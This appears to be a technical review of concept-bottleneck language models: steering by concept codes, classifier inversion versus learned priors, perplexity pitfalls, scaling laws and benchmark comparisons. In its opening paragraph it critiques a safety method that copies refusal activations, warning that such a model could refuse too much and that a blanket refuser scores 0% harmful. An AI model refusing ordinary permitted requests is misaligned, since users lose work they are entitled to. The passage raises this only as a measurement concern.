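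Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. It combines suppression with a method that records the concept activations for the reply "I cannot help with that" and copies them into the model's response to a harmful prompt. The company reports that harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%. The reduction was larger than in the comparison model, a LLaMA-8B base model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

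The comparison uses two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of concept control. A fairer test would fine-tune Steerling on the same 10,000 examples. The post also gives no results for harmless prompts. A model that refused every request would have a harmful response rate of 0%, and copying the activations of a refusal could easily make a model refuse too much. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun testing the method's reliability. Because 29% of the prompts still produced harmful responses, concept control would need other safeguards.

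## Setting several attributes at once

Suppose a user wants a positive review of an Asian restaurant, in the past tense and in a style labelled female, but no review in the training data has all four labels. Bing and Shao's generator takes a code of 32 numbers for each attribute, and nobody knows in advance which numbers correspond to the past tense. Bing and Shao compared three ways of obtaining a code without a review to encode.

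### Three ways to choose a code

Classifier inversion searches for numbers that lead the model's own attribute classifiers to predict the requested labels. If *z*ₐ is the part of the code for attribute *a*, *W*ₐ is its classifier and *c*ₐ is the requested label, the search minimises

Σₐ CE(*W*ₐ*z*ₐ, *c*ₐ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, as in CB-LLM's concept loss.

This objective doesn't refer to the text or limit the size of the numbers in the code. Suppose a code gives "past" a logit 2 higher than "present", for a loss of 0.13. Doubling every number in the code doubles the gap to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.02. The search can keep lowering the loss this way even if no real review has a similar code.

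Reference encoding copies the code of one real review that has the requested labels. It needs an example of the exact combination the user wants, so Bing and Shao include it only for comparison.

The third method is a label-conditioned prior, a small network *g* that predicts a code directly from the labels. Bing and Shao train it after the main model is finished. They freeze the encoder *E* and minimise

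average of ‖*g*(*c*) − *E*(*x*)‖²

over training reviews *x* with labels *c*. A squared error is lowest at the average. If three reviews with the same labels have 1, 2 and 6 as the first number in their codes, the best prediction for that number is 3. For a combination absent from training, the network has to work from reviews that share some of the labels. If a number is typically 0.4 above average in past-tense reviews and 0.3 above average in positive ones, a reasonable guess for a positive past-tense review is 0.7 above average.

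### Results on restaurant reviews

The main test uses Fyelp, a set of restaurant reviews from the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its labels cover two sentiments, two genders, five cuisines and two tenses, which makes 40 combinations. A separate classifier checks each attribute in the generated text, and the score is the average of the four accuracies. Random guessing would score (50 + 50 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 42.5%.

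Bing and Shao's headline results come from models trained on 39 of the 40 combinations.

| Language model | Inversion, 39 seen combinations | Prior, the unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.99% | 55.18% |
| GPT-2-Medium (355 million) | 46.88% | 61.50% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45.34% | 64.18% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion) | 41.47% | 76.10% |

The two columns measure different things, and the comparison favours inversion in one respect because inversion only had to produce familiar combinations. Bing and Shao did not use its score on the unseen combination (negative, male, American and present tense) because that score was misleading. The judging classifiers tend to label garbled text as negative, male and present tense. Inversion on LLaMA therefore averaged 64% on this combination and was marked correct on gender every time, even though the perplexity of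 its text was about 1,180.

A fairer comparison is to train models on half of the combinations and test them on the other half. Zhong and colleagues choose the halves so that label pairs that are common in one are rare in the other. This is harder than a random split, on which two of their baselines lost almost no accuracy for new combinations.

| Language model | Inversion | Reference encoding | Prior |
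|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.47% | 49.46% | 55.91% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 52.82% | 62.04% | 60.48% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 50.75% | 67.79% | 69.53% |

The prior still beats inversion on the unseen half, by 7 to 19 percentage points, but inversion now scores 6 to 10 points above chance. The problem with default answers probably affects this split too, although Bing and Shao describe it as free of that problem. On the half used for training, inversion scored only 40.14%, 34.82% and 34.51% for the same three models. Averaging the two halves gives 44.3%, 43.8% and 42.6%, all close to chance. We would expect this if the judges' default answers happened to match more of the labels in the unseen half. Inversion probably has almost no control in either half, and the prior's real advantage on new combinations may be larger than the table shows.

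The ordering was the same on Amazon product reviews, which have two sentiments and six topics. On seen combinations, inversion got the topic right 20.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 74.3% for the prior. It got the sentiment right 72.8% of the time, so it can retain some control over a simple attribute.

### Why the inverted codes fail

To find the cause, Bing and Shao measured how far each code was from the codes of 4,000 training reviews. They measured how many standard deviations each number in a code was from its training average, then combined these distances. A real review's code was typically 1.0 away. Inverted codes were 3.3 away on GPT-2 and 3.7 on LLaMA, while the prior's codes were 0.5 and 0.6 away.

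The generator learned to respond to codes from real reviews, and a code far outside that range produces far larger changes than any code used in training. On LLaMA, an inverted code changed the hidden values by 3.3 times their size at the first layer and 85 times their size at the last. Averaged over the layers, the change was about 40 times that produced by a real review's code. The generated text became repeated words or fluent passages about something else, such as city news.

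On GPT-2, the effect was only 2.7 times that of a real code, yet control failed just as completely. The size of the disturbance therefore does not predict how much the text degrades. Bing and Shao say they cannot explain why the size differs so much between models.

They did test the diagnosis by pulling the codes back. They repeated the search with a penalty:

CE(*W*ₐ*z*ₐ, *c*ₐ) + *β* × *R*(*z*ₐ)

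*R* is the average squared distance from the training average, again in standard deviations, and *β* sets the strength of this penalty. On seen combinations, accuracy rose to 57.4% on GPT-2 and 52.8% on LLaMA, and perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. A second penalty, which applied only to numbers more than two standard deviations from that average, also raised accuracy by about 9 points. Because the generator stayed the same, these gains are strong evidence that distance from the training codes caused much of the failure.

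The penalties did not restore full control. The prior scored 67.7% on GPT-2 and 81.7% on LLaMA for the same seen combinations, while a penalty that pulled each attribute towards the average code for its requested label scored 60.7% and 52.7%.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because the classifiers use so little of the code. A two-label linear classifier depends on only one direction in the 32 numbers, the difference between its two lists of weights. The generator can respond to all the other directions, and inversion has no information about them, while the prior fills in every number from real codes. But the label-specific penalty also supplies that information, and it did not help LLaMA. Bing and Shao instead credit the prior's use of averages for whole combinations of attributes, where the penalties treat each attribute separately. They could test this by feeding the generator each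 label's average code directly, without any search.

Classifier-guided search can work if it stays close to states the model normally produces. *Beyond Linear Steering* trains a classifier on an ordinary model's hidden activations and uses its gradients to steer several attributes at once. This method outperformed strong baselines on three model families. Kulkarni found that concept interventions in image generators succeeded more often when they were chosen by optimisation.

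### Why an average code works better than a real one

The prior beat reference encoding, which copies the code of a real review, in most comparisons. Bing and Shao attribute this to the accidents of wording and style that a single review's code carries along with its labels. On GPT-2-Medium, code values had a standard deviation of 0.43 among reviews with identical labels, compared with 0.33 between the average codes of different label combinations. Copying one review therefore brings in more variation unrelated to the labels than variation due to them.

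They checked this on GPT-2 by averaging the codes of several reviews with the same labels. Accuracy on seen combinations rose from 61.5% with one review to 63.7% with 64 reviews and 68.1% with 256, about the same as the prior's 67.7%.

Averaging more codes improved the results, as the explanation predicts, but two thirds of the improvement came between 64 and 256 reviews. Averaging 64 codes already reduces the accidental variation to an eighth of its original size, so there should have been little left to gain. The half-unseen split showed a similar late jump. Bing and Shao ran the 256-review version only once, so another difference between the runs may have contributed.

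Keeping the natural variation in the codes seems to make control worse. Better support for this comes from a network that learned the whole range of codes for each combination and drew one at random. It scored 57.2% on GPT-2 and 70.0% on LLaMA, more than 10 points below the prior on both.

When Bing and Shao replaced the prior with the average code of the most similar seen combination, accuracy on unseen combinations was 3 to 10 points lower. The prior must therefore have learned something about how labels combine, beyond the averages of seen combinations.

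### Getting all four attributes right

A user who asks for four attributes wants all four in the same review, but the scores above are averages that count each attribute separately. In one run on the single unseen combination, the prior on LLaMA got sentiment right in 98.1% of texts, gender in 67.6%, cuisine in 64.9% and tense in 75.0%. The share of texts with all four right could be from 6% to 65%, depending on how often the errors fall in the same texts. If the errors were independent, it would be about 32%.

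Bing and Shao list this joint accuracy among their measures but report it only for inversion on an artificial task, where it was at most 0.5%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. The released version of the LLaMA model, kabing's *Llama-3.2-1B-cbctg-prior*, includes the prior and both alternatives, so other researchers could calculate the missing figure.

A related experiment by Bing and Shao shows that keeping attributes in separate parts of the code does not keep them separate in the text. They took two reviews that differed in all four attributes, combined the numbers for one attribute from the first review with those for the other three from the second, and generated a text. On Fyelp, all four attributes came out as intended in only 6.3% of cases on LLaMA and 4.7% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% for guessing. These codes came from single reviews, so the prior should do better.

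Gender was the weakest attribute, and with GPT-2-Medium its accuracy was well below chance. The prior averaged 59.52% over all four attributes on the unseen half and 72.34% when Bing and Shao left out gender. These figures imply a gender accuracy of about 21%, so at most about 21% of the texts can have had all four attributes right. Chance is 50%, so the model usually wrote in the style of the other gender, although Bing and Shao call gender "near-chance".

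An uneven split could explain this. If most reviews in the training half were labelled female, the generator would tend to write in that style and fail on a mostly male unseen half. The judges' default answer of "male" would then also raise inversion's score there, as seen above.

### Fluency and published alternatives

The prior's texts read much better than the inverted ones. Bing and Shao had Claude Opus 4.7 judge GPT-2's output for 20 combinations of attributes. It rated all 20 texts from the prior as fluent reviews, compared with 16 from reference encoding and none from inversion. Of the three requested labels (sentiment, cuisine and tense), the prior matched 2.45 on average, reference encoding 1.90 and inversion 0.80. Guessing would match 1.2. Fluent text can still miss the request. For example, one sample meant to be a negative review of a bar complained about a small portion of pizza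 and then praised the waiter.

The concept code did not beat the best existing method on a language model of the same size. Zhong and colleagues' Meta-CTRL puts the requested labels in front of the text and trains the model to handle recombined labels. With GPT-2-Medium, it scored 68.69% when one combination was unseen and 65.77% when half were, while Bing and Shao's prior scored 61.50% and 59.52%. LLaMA's 76.10% is higher, but that model has about three times as many parameters.

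The comparison is also inexact, even though both studies used the same benchmark. Zhong and colleagues averaged their first score over all 40 choices of the unseen combination, whereas Bing and Shao used only one, which may have been unusually easy or hard.

Concept codes gave stronger control than Meta-CTRL over familiar combinations but carried over less well to new ones, which the test was designed to measure. On the half of the combinations used for training, the prior with GPT-2-Medium scored 78.5%, compared with 69.45% for Meta-CTRL. On the unseen half, the same run of the prior fell to 59.1%, while Meta-CTRL lost less than 4 points.

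Prompting looked surprisingly weak in this benchmark. Given five example reviews, LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 scored between 43% and 47% on unseen combinations. GPT-3.5 got the sentiment right only about 60% of the time, even though it could easily write a positive review on request, which suggests that the prompts were at fault. These 2023 results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a clear instruction.

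### Does the problem affect single-unit concepts?

The model's own classifiers labeled the inverted codes as having the requested attributes, but the generated text lacked them. This cannot happen in quite the same way in CB-LLM, because each concept is a single number and a search has no other directions to get wrong. The number can be unusual only in size, as it may be when a user sets "sport" to 100.

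Setting "sport" to 100 guarantees a high concept reading, so the reading is not evidence that the text is about sport. CB-LLM without adversarial training also had accurate readings but weak control, although the cause was bypass rather than an unusual code.

Bing and Shao also compared the designs directly on Yelp reviews, setting only one attribute and using Llama-3-8B and CB-LLM's own judge. They reproduced CB-LLM's steerability score of 0.950, so the simpler design did nearly as well as their prior, which scored 0.964.

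Inverted codes scored 0.916 with the same judge, even though their text was garbled, with a perplexity of 432. A second classifier gave them 0.500, which is chance. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to a judge that labels text "positive" by default, but this cannot fully explain it, because the judge also correctly labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative. The texts probably still contained words associated with the requested sentiment.

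A model can therefore score high on steerability and still produce unusable text. Sun and colleagues report a perplexity of only 13 for CB-LLM's steered Yelp texts, so those texts do not seem to have had this problem, but the steerability score alone could not have ruled it out.

Steerling adds directions to the hidden state, which is closer to Bing and Shao's case because later layers have to process the change. Nguyen describes adding, removing and combining several concepts in this way. Each extra concept moves the hidden state further from its usual range. Two directions at right angles, each with strength 10, shift it by about 14, and four such directions shift it by 20. Madsen and colleagues steered towards one concept at a time in their tests, so their quality scores may not hold for combinations.

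Correcting a mistake may be even harder than setting a style or subject. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) overwrote Steerling-8B's concept activations and tested interventions on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper concludes that such methods cannot correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

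## What is lost in fluency and capability

A concept layer can make a model worse in three ways. The model's ordinary text may become less fluent, its text may deteriorate when a user steers the model, and it may have less knowledge or reasoning ability than a model trained without the layer. Any of these problems can occur without the others. For example, a generator might write good reviews until a user sets "negative" to 100, and a model that writes fluently could still fail at arithmetic.

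### The fluency of CB-LLM's text

Sun and colleagues generated texts without a prompt using CB-LLM and an ordinary fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, then calculated the texts' perplexity with the original Llama-3-8B. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to that model.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | CB-LLM without adversarial training | CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 84.70 | 59.19 | 116.22 |
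| Yelp | 6.62 | 12.39 | 13.03 |
| AG News | 12.52 | 17.93 | 18.25 |
| DBpedia | 41.50 | 35.13 | 37.59 |

CB-LLM's perplexity was 37% higher than the ordinary model's on SST2, 46% higher on AG News and 97% higher on Yelp, but 9% lower on DBpedia. The Yelp difference means the judge gave the ordinary model's tokens a typical probability of about 15% and CB-LLM's about 8%. Sun and colleagues describe the two models' perplexity as similar, which is fair only for DBpedia.

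They discount these gaps, arguing that a difference between 7 and 13 should not matter when incoherent text can score around 500. This does rule out gibberish on Yelp, AG News and DBpedia, but one grammatical review can still be worse than another.

CB-LLM's average perplexity on SST2 might include some incoherent texts. If Sun and colleagues averaged the perplexities of separate texts, and seven of every eight texts had a perplexity of 60 while the eighth had 500, the average would be 115, close to CB-LLM's score.

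Adversarial training, which gave the named units most of their control, seems to reduce fluency only slightly. It raised perplexity by 2% to 7% on three of the datasets. On Yelp and AG News, most of the gap from the ordinary model was present without adversarial training, so the concept layer or the losses that train it are the more likely cause. On SST2, however, perplexity nearly doubled with adversarial training. The version without it also scored better than the ordinary model, which suggests that the SST2 figures are unreliable.

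The paper describes the texts scored in the table as generated without a prompt, but doesn't say whether a concept was overwritten during generation. If CB-LLM's texts were steered, the gaps combine the effect of having a concept layer with the effect of using it to steer. Scoring the same model with and without an intervention would separate the two.

### How bad text can get a good perplexity

Text gets a lower, and therefore better, perplexity when another model can predict it easily, and repetition is very easy to predict. Suppose a model writes "The food was great." and repeats the sentence until it reaches 100 tokens. If the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the first five tokens and 0.9 to each of the other 95, the perplexity is 1.24. A varied review whose tokens all have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, which is a much worse score than the useless repetition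 gets.

Dull text also lowers perplexity, though to a lesser degree. "The service was friendly" is more predictable than "The waiter remembered my daughter's name", but less informative. The ordinary model's perplexity of 6.62 on Yelp could therefore mean that its reviews were more fluent than CB-LLM's or that they were more generic. Cautious sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, also lowers perplexity without improving the model.

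The scores also depend on the judge's training data. SST2 consists of fragments of film reviews in lower case, with spaces before the punctuation. A model that learned this style well would produce text that a judge trained mostly on normal prose rates as unlikely. This may be why even the ordinary model scored 84.70 on SST2.

Perplexity can still detect garbled text, as it did with Bing and Shao's inverted codes. To measure smaller losses of quality, Sun and colleagues could have scored real Yelp reviews with the same judge. If these had a perplexity of about 13, CB-LLM would be the closer match and the ordinary model would look too predictable. Counting repeated phrases, or having human readers compare the texts blind, would also help show whether quality was lost.

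### Predicting real proteins

Ismail and colleagues measured CB-pLM's perplexity in the standard way, on real sequences, using 10,000 antibodies from a public dataset. A model cannot improve this score by repeating itself, because it does not choose the sequences.

| Model | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
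| Conditional model | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Conditional model that also predicts concepts | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein models with no concept input. CB-pLM did better than ESM2 at all three sizes they share. Against LBSTER, it did much better at 24 million parameters and 8% worse at 150 million. These comparisons show no large, consistent loss in performance.

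The two conditional models were trained on the same data as CB-pLM, which makes them closer controls. At 150 million parameters, CB-pLM's perplexity was 22% higher than that of the simpler conditional model. However, the conditional models also received the 14 properties that Biopython calculates from the complete protein, which contain information about the hidden amino acids. If a protein has 12 aromatic amino acids and only nine are visible, a model given the aromaticity can infer that three of the hidden ones are aromatic. CB-pLM did not receive this information, so the concept layer probably doesn't account for all of the 22%.

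The larger sizes have no control trained on the same data. Another team trained ESM2 with its own recipe, so CB-pLM's lead at 3 billion parameters could come from differences in training. CB-pLM also stopped improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, while ESM2 continued to improve. A bottleneck that hurts larger models more would produce this pattern, but so would a poorly tuned large model or a test that had become too easy. The 3-billion-parameter CB-pLM is also wider than the 650-million-parameter version but has fewer layers.

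Ismail and colleagues report that CB-pLM also performs comparably on downstream tasks, which use a trained model for something other than filling in masks. They suggest that learning physical properties may even improve a protein model. Such a benefit is more plausible for proteins than for text, because many of CB-pLM's concepts are measurable properties of the sequence.

### Quality after an intervention

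The same team checked whether steering produces unnatural proteins by measuring the likelihood that a separate protein model assigns to the new sequence. CB-pLM moved the requested properties in the right direction while largely preserving that likelihood.

Another test was to redesign siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large hydrophobic (water-avoiding) patch on its surface, to make it less hydrophobic by changing at most five amino acids. CB-pLM reduced hydrophobicity the second most, after LaMBO-2, a model trained to optimise only that property. CB-pLM's designs also remained natural by the same measure.

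These interventions change less of the sequence than steering a text does. The general tests masked only 5% of a protein, up to 25 amino acids. In CB-LLM's steering test, the intervention affected every token, and early mistakes became part of the context for later tokens. Naturalness also has the same weakness as the perplexity of generated text, because a likely sequence may not be a working protein.

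Madsen and colleagues reduced Steerling's loss of quality under steering by training with injections, which hardly changed the model's general abilities. In the short runs, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, was 38.4% with injection training and 37.0% without it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was 41.5% with it and 43.1% without.

### The size of the concept layer

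The concept layer also takes up memory and computing time. Steerling stores two tables for its named concepts, one to calculate the activations and one to hold the embeddings. Each has 33,732 × 4,096 entries, so together they contain 276 million parameters. The unnamed units add about 54 million in their compact form, bringing the total to 330 million, or about 4% of the model's parameters.

In a small model with the same concepts, the concept layer is larger than the transformer. The smallest transformer in Madsen and colleagues' scaling study has 9.2 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, and its concept layer has 73.6 million, or 89% of the total. This share falls quickly as the transformer grows, because the concept tables grow in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while a transformer's main weights grow with the square of that length and with the number of layers.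 The share is about 26% for a transformer of 400 million parameters and 12% for one of 1.5 billion. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be below 1% in the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same. They also hope to build models with millions of concepts, which would raise the share again.

By their formula, the concept layer's share of the training computation per token also falls as models grow, from about two thirds in the smallest model to about 3% in Steerling-8B. Labelling the training text with a separate model of 0.6 billion parameters probably added about another 2% to Steerling's total, assuming two operations per parameter per token.

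### What a fixed offset would mean

The strongest claim about capability comes from the scaling study. In their shorter summary of the work, Madsen and colleagues write that the loss in capability is "a fixed offset" and does not grow with scale.

In an invented example, an ordinary model has a loss of 3.0 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) with a small training budget and 2.5 with a large one. If a concept layer adds a fixed offset of 0.1, the losses become 3.1 and 2.6, and the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average, whatever the budget. If the layer instead adds a penalty that grows with the training budget, the losses might become 3.1 and 2.8.

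A fixed gap in loss can still take a growing multiple of the training compute to close as losses fall. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.87, as Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary autoregressive models, then lowering the loss from 3.1 to 3.0 takes about 1.7 times as much compute, and lowering it from 2.6 to 2.5 takes about 1.9 times as much.

### What the scaling study measured

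For comparison with their small concept models, Madsen and colleagues also trained autoregressive and diffusion models without a concept layer. At each compute budget, they fitted a curve through the results for four to six model sizes to estimate the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then described how this loss falls with compute *C*:

best loss = *a* × *C*^*α*

A more negative *α* means that the loss falls faster.

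| Type of model | *α* without concepts | *α* with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

In both types of model, loss fell faster with increasing compute when the concept layer was present. The 90% confidence intervals for the exponents with and without the layer do not overlap for either type. This supports the claim that the loss penalty does not grow, but it contradicts the summary's description of "the same slope and a small constant gap", because the gap changes with compute if the exponents differ. The technical report instead claims that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small fixed amount for each type of model. It plots the losses but does not state the size of the gap.

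Madsen and colleagues do not believe that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, although the exponents imply this if taken literally. They attribute the steeper fall in loss to the oversized concept layer in the smallest models. In the smallest transformer, the layer uses two thirds of the computation, so at a fixed budget the model could train on only about a third as much text as it could without the layer, and its loss is unusually high. As the models grow, this handicap shrinks, and the loss falls faster than it would from growth alone.

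The explanation is convincing, but it also weakens the evidence, because a second handicap could be growing with model size even as the overall handicap shrinks. Researchers could separate the two effects by scaling the number of concepts with the model, so that the layer always took up the same share of the computation.

The comparison is also limited by the range of compute it covers. Madsen and colleagues describe their study as covering three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the small models ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 760 times as much compute as the largest model without concepts, so the study cannot directly measure the gap at that size.

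### The prediction for Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues also used the small concept models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. A simple power law predicted about 2.25. A more flexible formula, which treats model size and the amount of text separately and allows the loss to level off above zero, predicted 2.61. The measured loss was 2.72, which is 0.11 nats above the second prediction, or about 12% higher in perplexity.

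This is a good prediction for such a long extrapolation, and it would help a company plan a larger model of the same kind. But it compares concept models only with each other, so it would have been just as accurate if an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had reached 2.7 or 2.3. The error of 0.11 may also be as large as the performance gap we want to measure between concept models and ordinary ones.

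The same formula estimates that ordinary diffusion models would approach a loss of 2.658 with unlimited size and text. If this limit were exact, no ordinary diffusion model could beat Steerling by more than about 0.06 nats. However, its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.95 to 2.84, and the upper end is above the loss Steerling has already achieved. For both types of model, the estimated limits are about 0.7 lower with concepts than without, but they are even less certain, so they don't show that naming concepts improves a model's eventual limit.

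Comparing these losses with published values for other diffusion models would not help either. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound, and changing how this bound was estimated shifted it by up to one nat on the same models. Madsen and colleagues used the same method for both models in each pair, so this problem does not affect their comparisons between models with and without concepts.

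### A stricter bottleneck costs more

The measured loss in fluency and capability may be small partly because Steerling's concept layer restricts so little. In the finished model, the complete hidden state still reaches the output layer.

Madsen and colleagues trained a small model without a residual, which forced every prediction through the concept layer. From the first tokens of training, its loss was higher than that of the same model with a residual, and the final gap was large. They plot the loss but don't give its value, so the fall in HellaSwag accuracy described earlier is the clearest measure of how much the model got worse. They kept the residual partly because they did not know how this penalty would compound in larger models, which remains an open question.

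An even stricter design would also remove the unnamed units. Ismail and colleagues expect this to cause "unacceptable performance losses", but they did not test it.

A builder can reduce the loss of capability by letting more of the prediction bypass the named concepts. If a new version of Steerling matched an ordinary model exactly and its named concepts supplied only 5% of each logit, no capability would be lost, but the explanations would cover very little of the prediction. Anyone who claims that interpretability sacrifices little capability should also report the named concepts' share of the logits, which Madsen and colleagues do not report.

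### General benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. The average for base models covers seven tests of common sense, school science, academic knowledge and mathematics. The average for instruction-tuned models covers six tests, including four of those seven. Compute figures are relative to Steerling-8B's.

| Model | Compute | MMLU, base | GSM8K, base | Average, base | Average, instruction-tuned |
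|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average is about six points below the mean of the other six models and almost 16 points below OLMo 2. The six-point gap is the basis for the claim that it comes within roughly 10% of them. All six are small models released between 2023 and 2025, and they perform far below the best models of late 2026. Being competitive with them shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not that a concept layer could be added to a leading model without hurting its performance.

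Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one test, GSM8K. Without it, Steerling averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling scored 14.0% on GSM8K after pretraining, about the same as LLaMA2, and reached 44.4% after mid-training on a mixture with extra mathematics. The lead therefore reflects the choice of training data more than the concept layer.

Compute is also a poor predictor of these models' scores. OLMo 2 beat LLaMA3 by seven points with about a quarter of the compute, and LLaDA beat LLaMA2 by almost 14 points with about equal compute. Training recipes make so much difference that we can't use Steerling's smaller compute budget to estimate how much of its deficit to expect.

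LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling, because it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It scored ten points higher on average. It led by 20 points on MMLU and by more than 23 on each of the mathematics tests, but the two models were level on HellaSwag, and Steerling was ahead on everyday physical reasoning and school science.

Steerling's other training choices could easily explain gaps of this size. Its MMLU score peaked around the middle of pretraining, then fell by about a quarter as the schedule masked more of the text. Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of masking by continuing training from the end of pretraining in two ways, each for 10 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with masking spread evenly over all levels, but fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, with heavy masking.

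For mathematics, the training data seem to have mattered most. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. Another 10-billion-token run, with half of its text from a mathematics collection, raised the GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.1%. Even after full mid-training, the model still scored only 8.5% and 11.0% on two programming tests.

These experiments show that masking and data had large effects, but they do not rule out an effect from the concept layer. We might expect that layer to harm mathematical performance most, because an exact number is harder to express through concepts than a topic or a tone. The uneven gap with LLaDA fits both explanations.

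Steerling fell further behind after instruction tuning. It dropped below DeepSeek, and LLaDA's lead grew from 10 to 21 points, although the averages cover different tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, LLaDA rose from 45.9% to 88.5%, while Steerling fell from 52.3% to 50.5%. Some of this may be due to the testing method, since the tuned models had to write out their answers. Steerling followed LLaDA's tuning recipe in several respects but used different data, and the other models' scores come from several reports.

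At least one fault of the tuned model had little to do with concepts. The model sometimes filled a 64-token block with end-of-text markers, from the last position to the first, leaving no text. Madsen and colleagues traced this to the many markers at the ends of blocks in the tuning data, and fixed it by preventing the model from choosing the marker.

No comparison in the table isolates the effect of the concept layer, because none of the other models is Steerling without that layer. Such a model would need the same transformer, data and masking schedule, and training it would take roughly as long as pretraining Steerling. It would take less compute to train two models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, one with the concept layer and one without, on several hundred billion tokens each. That would still extend the comparison well beyond the training budgets in the scaling study.
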